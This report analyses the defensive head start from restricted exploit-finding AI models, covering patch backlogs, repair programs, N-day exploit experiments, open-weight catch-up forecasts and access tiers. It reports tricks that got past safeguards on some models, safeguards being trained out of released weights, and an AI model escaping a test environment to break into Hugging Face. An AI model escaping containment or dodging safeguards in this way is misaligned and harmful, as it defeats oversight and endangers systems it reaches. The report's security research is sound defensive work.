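| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, the share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while the number of reports grew by about 149 a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to work through the reports they already have.

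Many of those reports were recent, so a low share of patches is unsurprising. The reports that maintainers had received by 22 May are a fairer test, because by November they were all more than five months old. Even if each of the 629 patches fixed one of those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The real share must be lower, since some of the patches were surely for later reports.

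The comparison with OSS-Fuzz is slightly unfair to Anthropic. Projects had signed up for OSS-Fuzz, and its reports typically came with an input that triggered the bug. Of Anthropic's first 1,596 reports, 1,129 had no outside review. Anthropic also found in the autumn that many of its reports duplicated one another. If a quarter of the early reports were duplicates, the maximum share that maintainers could have patched rises from 39% to 53%, still well below 71%.

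Anthropic probably misses some patches in its count, because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory or answering the report. Anthropic then has to find the fix by having Claude search the project's code changes. Some of the patches it counts may also not be available to users yet. Anthropic describes the patched stage in one place as fixes that maintainers have released, and in another as patches that have "landed", which can happen weeks before a release.

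Garrity counts far fewer fixes, 217, only 15 more than in early September, and calls the numbers damning. His figure covers entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. It probably understates the total, because his own search of public records found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and publication usually comes with a fix. He also interprets a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws first, but Anthropic uses that label for repeats of its own findings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German check of Garrity's analysis, also concludes that part of his criticism is right and part rests on a misreading. Anthropic's own figures support his criticism that repair is slow.

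Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. In its May update, Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports concerned flaws of high or critical severity, and that 75 of these (14%) had patches. Among the less serious flaws, about 2% had patches (22 of 1,066). Part of the difference may come from timing, because Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws and may have reported them earlier. Still, the remaining danger is probably smaller than one would infer from the number of unpatched reports.

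The update also reports that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, about one in seven at the time, so the typical severe flaw must have gone unpatched for longer.

### Why maintainers fall behind

Anthropic's reports average only seven or eight per project, but maintainers also receive reports from many other senders. The website of Akrites, a program for coordinating open-source repairs, describes a popular library receiving five differently worded reports of the same vulnerability from five people in one week, according to a mailing-list message on Openwall (2026). A maintainer has to work out that all five describe one flaw before fixing it. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

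Anthropic now takes a project's existing workload into account when deciding whom to contact. This is considerate, but it means some reports wait on Anthropic's private list instead of in the maintainer's inbox, and the flaws remain in the software either way.

Letting AI write the patches would help only if someone checked them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes that 1Password and Veracode, two software security companies, have shown that AI-written patches can create new security risks. Reviewing a patch usually takes less time than writing one, but the same few people who know the code have to do it.

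### What companies fixed in their own software

The dashboard leaves out most of the vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced in October that the program's members had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. Outsiders can follow only those 5,500 on the dashboard, about 4% of the verified total.

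More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large, because its figures come from a survey of only some members. That may well be right, but it is a guess about organizations that did not answer, and they may have found fewer flaws than those that did.

The number of these 129,000 flaws that members repaired matters more for a head start. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Reuters' report of the announcement in Claims Journal, doesn't give that number. "Verified" corresponds to the dashboard's confirmed stage, when a flaw may still be far from fixed. Nobody outside the program can therefore tell whether members fixed nearly all of the flaws or only a small share.

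The partial signs here are more encouraging than those for open source. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it announced in April. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Oracle told Anthropic that it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them severe. Because Cloudflare runs many of its systems itself, it can often repair a flaw and install the fix in one step, without waiting for customers.

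Published vulnerabilities give a broader picture, because software makers usually publish a flaw in their own product along with its fix. Across its 21 organizations, Epoch AI counted more than 3.5 times as many high- or critical-severity flaws in June as in the worst month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. As with the April and May counts, part of the rise may reflect more searching. The count also leaves out flaws that companies fix without telling anyone.

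The rise means more work for the people who install updates, though not 3.5 times as much. One monthly Windows update can fix hundreds of flaws, and an administrator has to test and install it only once. The extra work falls mainly on organizations that handle severe flaws one at a time, or that use many products with separate update schedules.

Companies can also repair their own code much faster than volunteers can handle reports from strangers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning tool Claude Security, business customers used it with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, 30 times the later pace in open source. These customers did not have to persuade an unpaid maintainer or coordinate a disclosure. Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many others the customers left unpatched, so the figures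 show a difference in speed but not in the share of flaws repaired. They also show that much of this repair did not depend on access to the restricted model.

### Programs to speed up repair

Three programs that began in the summer of 2026 try to relieve maintainers, each in a different way.

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June, tries to reduce duplicate work. Its 19 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. A shared team takes in reports of flaws in important open-source packages, works out fixes with the maintainers, and coordinates disclosure. A maintainer should then receive one confirmed report with a tested patch instead of five conflicting reports. If a package has no active maintainer, Akrites will make the repairs itself.

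According to the mailing-list message on Openwall, this last promise applies only where nobody is maintaining the package. A volunteer who is active but months behind keeps the final responsibility, so Akrites can give only as much help as that person has time to accept. The team was to begin taking reports in September, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026), so it has had little time to affect the November figures.

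Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, collects reports of flaws, ranks them and passes them on to the organizations that need to act. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June. When the White House (2026) launched it in July, it said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in reports and would reduce duplicate scanning, but did not say how many flaws had been repaired. Companies take part voluntarily. Practitioners quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* objected that the program appears to do little about the shortage of people to make repairs. The experts in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises overblown, but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first. That help could matter a good deal when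 a security team faces several times the usual number of severe flaws.

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in Claude credits, through Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, for organizations that help open-source maintainers. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that others can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large grants to learn what works.

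Credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches, but not for a volunteer to take a week off work to review them. Anthropic had previously given $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations, about a ninth of the value of the new credits. If skilled people's time is the scarcest resource, as Pesoli and colleagues argue, a dollar of cash would probably produce more fixes than a dollar of credits. OpenAI's Patch the Planet gives more attention to this problem by having experts help maintainers check reports and complete the fixes.

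Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, wants Akrites to judge itself by how many systems install a patch rather than by how many patches it publishes. This would be a better measure than any on Anthropic's dashboard, but it is much harder to collect because an open-source project usually doesn't know who runs its software.

### From patch to exploit

The danger of leaving a patch uninstalled depends on how quickly attackers can turn it into an exploit. This used to take skilled people weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry malware began spreading 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched vulnerabilities.

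*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) measured how fast Anthropic's models could do the same work. The study started with 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each patch, the model received the changed code and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but it had no internet access and could not read the private bug report. It first had to show that it understood the flaw by crashing the old version but not the new one. It then had to build a complete exploit that read a secret file on the old version only. Each model had three attempts at each step.

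| Model | Firefox flaws it could trigger (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws it could trigger (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In 50 attempts at triggering each flaw, it succeeded every time on seven of the 18. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

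The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model had to start as an ordinary user and take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours for about $2,200. It built eight complete exploits for $15,700, about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close several times but never completed an exploit.

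The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which updates are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit for at least one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Microsoft bases its ratings on what human researchers can do, so an organization that delays updates because of a low rating may be exposed to an attacker with a strong model.

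None of these exploits would be enough for a real attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker must also find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic was also testing its own models, on two pieces of software and a fairly small number of flaws. But both programs are hard targets, and writing the exploit was the step attackers most often lacked the skill to do.

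The experiment also helps to fill a gap in the earlier model of when a published fix does harm, which gave a formula only for attackers who can exploit every fix. More generally, let $c$ be the share of fixes that attackers can turn into exploits. A search by defenders then leaves attackers with fewer usable flaws only if

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{c(1-a)}{a + c(1-a)}$$

where $p/q$ is the share of published fixes that users have installed and $a$ is the share of flaws that attackers would have found themselves. On the Firefox patches, $c$ was 2/18 for Opus 4.8 and 8/18 for Mythos Preview. With $a$ = 0.5, the share that users must install rises from 10% to 31% when attackers move from the weaker model to the stronger one. With $a$ = 0.1, it rises from 50% to 80%.

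A stronger model would also find more flaws without help, which would raise $a$ and lower the required share again, though nobody knows by how much. Still, the figures support the earlier argument for withholding a model that is good at writing exploits.

### How quickly fixes reach machines

The patch gap has several parts, and the user controls only some of them. Firefox is open source, so anyone can see a fix as soon as Mozilla adds it to the code. For the 18 patches in the study, Mozilla then took a median of 19 days to release a version of Firefox with the fix. Users could do nothing during that time except stop using the browser. Mythos Preview built its first exploit within an hour, from a patch that users would not receive for another 18 days.

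Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one, which should shorten this wait considerably. It can also release an urgent fix as a separate update. Releasing fixes sooner helps every Firefox user at once, so it may do more good than persuading people to restart their browsers a day earlier.

Windows does not have this problem, because attackers cannot normally see a fix before Microsoft releases the update. The delay comes after release. Many organizations use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that sends updates to groups of machines in stages so that a faulty update does not break them all at once. Xiao and colleagues say that Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organization's enrolled machines and forces a restart only on day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before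 any of those machines received the update.

Firefox and Autopatch are both faster than most alternatives. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now gives federal civilian agencies between three and 60 days to fix a flaw, depending on its severity, according to *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. In the UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only about a third of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Fixes that pass through several companies take even longer, as *Aftershock* found for Android.

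Updating faster also has risks. Organizations stage updates because a bad patch can stop a hospital's computers, just as an attacker can. Waiting two weeks for others to discover such problems was sensible when exploits took a month to appear. Now an organization has to weigh the chance of a broken update against the chance that attackers will have an exploit the next day.

### Who gains from a fix and who loses

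The table shows how long different owners would be exposed if attackers took 30 days to write an exploit, as was common before AI, or one day. An owner is exposed from the day the exploit is finished until the day the fix is installed, with both dates counted from when the fix becomes visible.

| Owner | Fix installed after | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes 1 day |
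|---|---|---|---|
| Company that repairs a service on its own servers | Less than a day | 0 | 0 |
| Windows machine that restarts at the Autopatch deadline | 11 days | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox user who updates on release day | 19 days | 0 | 18 |
| Federal agency at the longest CISA deadline | 60 days | 30 | 59 |
| Device that never receives the fix | Never | Every day from day 30 | Every day from day 1 |

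Companies that can repair their own services gain the most from a head start. They remove flaws that attackers might have found, and they do so before anyone can learn about those flaws from the fix. Many of Glasswing's members can do this for at least part of their software.

People who get prompt automatic updates should also be safer overall. Exploits used to take so long to write that these people had the fix first, whereas now they are exposed to each flaw for one or two weeks. But once the update is installed, the flaw is gone for good. Attackers who found the flaw themselves could otherwise have used it for months or years. The more flaws attackers could have found on their own, the greater the overall benefit.

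For organizations that take months to update, the answer depends on how capable attackers are. If each exploit takes weeks of expert work, attackers will target only a few of the patched flaws, and a slow organization may escape. An attacker with a model like Mythos Preview can work through a month's patches for a few thousand dollars. In November, The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Two GeoServer Flaws as Researchers Warn of Unauthenticated RCE Chains* (2026) reported attacks on two newly patched flaws in GeoServer, which organizations use to publish maps and other geographic data. GeoServer's users had little time to react, whether or not those attackers used AI.

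A slow organization can also build up risk during an access window without noticing. It may leave hundreds of fixes uninstalled without being harmed, but when attackers get an equally good model, they can go back through all of those fixes and choose the most useful flaws to exploit. The organization can avoid this by catching up any time before the window closes, so a warning shortly before then would be valuable.

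Owners of devices that cannot be updated do not have that option. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household equipment. Some can be stopped for maintenance only at fixed times. Others run software that only the manufacturer can change, and the manufacturer may have lost interest or gone out of business. A fix for a library inside such a device does not help the owner. If attackers would not otherwise have found the flaw, the fix creates a danger that the owner cannot remove.

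These owners can still use the access window to reduce the harm from a break-in. They can disconnect devices that do not need the internet, put the others behind equipment that does receive updates, and plan replacements for the most dangerous ones. A hospital that moves an old scanner onto a separate network protects it from many attackers without changing its software. But somebody has to tell the hospital which scanner contains the vulnerable library, and a count of patches published upstream does not provide that information.

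## How long the head start lasts

An organization that plans to catch up on its updates before the access window closes needs to know when it will close. That date depends on what counts as closing, and there are at least four possible definitions, some of which give dates months apart.

- **A rival developer builds an equally capable model.** Attackers gain nothing if the rival restricts its model too, but the original developer can no longer decide alone how long everyone else waits.
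- **The public gets such a model behind filters.** If the filters reliably block harmful requests, attackers still lack the capability.
- **Anyone can get such a model without working filters.** This mainly happens when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People who download them can run the model on their own computers and train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies.
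- **Investigators see attackers using such a model.** They may notice long after the attacks begin.

For the owner of an unpatched machine, the date to plan for is usually the day the weights of a capable model are released. That is when any attacker can first get the tool, and the date is publicly known.

### The forecasts

Anthropic twice forecast that defenders' head start would last another 6 to 12 months. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to be widely available within that time. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that many other companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic gave no calculation for either forecast. Together, the forecasts imply a head start of roughly 7 to 14 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

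IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* forecast that adversaries would match Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and its Mythos Preview by November "or sooner". It added about seven months, an estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones in general ability, to each model's release date. The forecast for Opus 4.6 was three months too late. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

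Epoch AI's best-known figure is that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. People can easily mistake this for a forecast of a date, which Epoch AI did not make. The figure comes from a cyber index that fits a straight line to leading models' combined benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, is about three months ahead of that line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

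"Seven months ahead of trend" means that the line would reach Mythos Preview's score in about November 2026. It doesn't mean that every rival needs seven months, because some rivals start above the line and others below it, and they improve at different speeds. If the leader is $x$ months ahead of trend, a rival is $y$ months ahead, and the rival improves at $v$ times the trend's pace, the rival catches up after

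$$\frac{x - y}{v}$$

months. On Epoch AI's central figures, OpenAI would need four months at the trend's pace. A developer six months behind the trend would need 13 months, or six and a half if it improved twice as fast. The two confidence intervals also overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 could have been much shorter than four months.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from a few hard tests of exploits and simulated break-ins, so the index is a poor guide to how long its lead in finding flaws would last.

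The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones by matching each to the older closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

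Adding four to seven months to 7 April gives a range from August to November 2026. AISI did not make that forecast, and warned that its results could not be used to predict whether downloadable models would repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump. But the range turned out to be more accurate than Anthropic's 6 to 12 months.

### Rivals and filtered models

Anthropic was only briefly the sole company with such a model. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for its own restricted program. By 23 June, 11 weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on "key benchmarks", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

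That may date the match too early. The one GPT-5.5-Cyber result in Epoch AI's index comes from CyberGym, where the best models already score close to the maximum. ExploitBench, which is much harder, gives a model 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model can get towards running its own code. Cheng and colleagues reported in May that Mythos Preview ran its own code using 21 of them. The only other model on the leaderboard to succeed with any flaw did so with two, helped by proprietary software built around it.

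The public got a filtered model even sooner, on 9 June, nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This model, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, Anthropic was still saying that no developer had strong enough safeguards. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which temporarily took the newer model from defenders as well as everyone else.

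The release of Fable 5 probably did little to help attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers later tried several simple tricks for getting past safeguards. The tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards on, but worked on Z.ai's newest model between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic chose the tricks and was testing its own product, so a determined attacker might do better against Claude. Still, the difference is large enough to treat the release of a model with safeguards and the release of a downloadable model as separate events.

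### Downloadable models

How soon downloadable models caught up depends on which skill matters. Breaking into a weakly protected network came first.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access to their networks.

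AISI and CAISI used almost the same words about Kimi K3 in July. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published the weights, and that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive tasks.

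The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit on any of 41 tasks, while leading US models did so on 20. The defenders' head start had lasted less than four months for break-ins to poorly protected networks, but it had not yet ended for difficult exploits.

The head start did not last much longer. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the later stage of training on particular kinds of task. That was enough to more than double GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests in two months. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that the model came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's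 own exploit tests. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", less than four months after Anthropic had forecast that they would take 6 to 12 months.

GLM-5.3 is further behind in other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six or seven months before August, which is early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

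An experiment on real software is more informative than either score. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. This was a more complete attack than the one Anthropic had set Mythos Preview in an earlier Firefox test, which asked for an exploit of the JavaScript engine on its own.

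Two details make the result less alarming. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments before the attacks became cheap, and the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers spent roughly another $100,000. GLM-5.3 had made this kind of attack on Firefox, but not on Chrome, affordable for criminals with modest budgets.

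In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. On a network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap between closed and downloadable models has "broadly held" since July.

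| What became available | Model and date | Weeks after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A Mythos-class model behind filters | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 9 |
| A rival's restricted model with similar benchmark scores | GPT-5.5-Cyber, by 23 June | 11 |
| Weights that can attack weakly defended networks | Kimi K3, due by 27 July | 16 |
| Weights that can build exploits for a current browser | GLM-5.3, due about 28 August | 20 |
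| Weights that match Mythos 5 on better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 30 to 34 |

### Have attackers used them?

Attackers were using AI well before the head start began. IAPS describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an operation. In early 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organizations and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. So an attack that uses AI doesn't prove that the head start has ended. Investigators would have to show that the attackers did something only a stronger model could do, and they rarely recover enough evidence for that.

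By mid-August, suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Kimi K3's weights had been due less than three weeks earlier, but the timing proves little because a state agency can build its own tools. The report also cites the July incident in which an AI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. That was a test of OpenAI's models that went wrong, not a criminal attack, but it showed that AI models' hacking skills work outside a simulation.

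Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A few weeks later, in October, so many critical vulnerabilities in popular products were disclosed that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because successful searching by defenders would also produce a wave of them. The lack of a catastrophe is also ambiguous, because two months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and quiet theft can take much longer to discover.

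IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These figures are less decisive than they look. If the averages group flaws by date of disclosure, the last one is bound to be low, because a flaw disclosed in March cannot yet have taken a year to exploit. Attackers may well have become faster, but any speedup came before anyone could download a Mythos-class model.

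### What makes a window longer or shorter

Developers can lengthen defenders' head start by filtering, delaying or weakening what they release. For downloadable models, these measures have so far gained little time. Z.ai's delay added two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting restrictions of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organizations register to use their most capable models for exploits. Z.ai also added filters and trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious requests, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, but Ament and colleagues, who described their attack as a security exercise, never triggered a refusal from Z.ai or any other company hosting the model.

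Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and refused no requests. It might have been stronger if Moonshot had kept the data. But if hacking skills come largely from general progress in coding, as they did for Mythos Preview, removing the hacking data will not remove them.

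Controls on the sale of advanced chips to China work more slowly. IAPS supports them because computing power helps attackers both train a model and run it. In AISI's simulated attacks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. But GLM-5.3 shows how far a company can get by training an existing model further, and chip controls do little to stop attacks that use models whose weights are already public. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of a successful run at about $42.

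Theft of the model's weights would shorten the head start most abruptly, because the thief would have the same model as the defenders, without its filters. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, is slower. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

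If distillation explains some of China's progress, restricting access to a model should protect it from being copied, since nobody can collect answers from a model they cannot query. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 lagged so far behind on exploits. That is plausible because public US models had filters against exploit requests and the strongest US model was not public. But copying doesn't always produce a weaker model. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting ten real flaws whose details were not public, so it could not have learned the answers in advance.

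Attackers can also get more out of the models they already have. Arizona State University's searches of the Linux kernel showed how much older models can gain from better methods. According to IAPS, even small models from late 2024 completed some simulated attacks when researchers gave them suitable tools and software to coordinate the steps. Improvements like these can shorten defenders' head start without a new model release, so outsiders have no date to watch for.

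### Long enough for what?

By Landolt and colleagues' estimates, defenders with Mythos Preview need about 19 weeks to find a given flaw, release a patch and get it installed everywhere. The older disclosure convention of 90 days plus 45 adds up to nearly the same time.

| If the window closes after | Work on a typical flaw must begin by |
|---|---|
| 9 to 11 weeks (filtered release, or a rival's match) | Too late from the start |
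| 16 weeks (Kimi K3) | Too late from the start |
| 20 weeks (GLM-5.3) | The end of week 1 |
| 30 to 34 weeks (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | The end of week 11 to 15 |

By this estimate, the window was barely long enough for flaws that defenders started work on in the first days, unless GLM-5.3 was still too weak to matter. But 19 weeks is a modelled average, and defenders vary enormously in speed. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single release in April, long before any of these dates. A company that repairs its own servers could have made good use of even a nine-week window.

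Industrial operators often install patches too rarely to take full advantage of a head start of a few months. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organizations in which only 15% patched industrial systems at least once a month, and most sectors did so quarterly or less often. A plant that updates every three months had one or two chances to patch between 7 April and the end of August, and each time could install only the fixes already available.

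A somewhat longer head start would have changed little for volunteer maintainers. They were making about 23 fixes a week, so twelve more weeks would have produced about 276 more patches. That is about 6% of the backlog that remained in November, two months after GLM-5.3's weights were due to be released.

Each stronger restricted model also gives defenders a new head start. If downloadable models stay about five months behind the best closed models, defenders with access to the closed models will keep getting each new tool about five months before attackers do. But each new head start covers only the flaws that the previous model missed. Attackers can already use downloadable models to look for many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April, including those that have been reported to maintainers but not yet fixed.

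## Who gets access, and who is left out

Each time a developer restricts access to a stronger model, only the defenders it admits get a new head start. Anthropic admitted about 50 organizations to Project Glasswing in April 2026 and expanded it to about 200 in June. Since October, any security team or researcher working alone has been able to apply to use Anthropic's restricted models. OpenAI and Google run similar programs with different rules.

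### From 50 organizations to three tiers

For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organizations, which were rare in the first group. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

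Anthropic did not name the new members, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources who said that two security companies, Netskope and Rubrik, had joined. A hospital that wants to know whether its software makers are in the program may have to ask each one.

Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on its public models for vetted security staff. It merged the two programs in October, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The combined program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The table summarizes the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

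| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
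| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations that want Red Team Access must attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, and they must provide evidence of their experience. A testing firm can qualify with credit for one recently published vulnerability. A small firm with neither that credit nor a recognized accreditation needs at least a year of registered history, two certified testers and proof of recent work, so a new startup may have to begin with Defense Access.

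The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. The Hacker News reports a test of Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. For users outside the program, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. But on tasks like those in the test, only vetting and monitoring protect against a dishonest red team.

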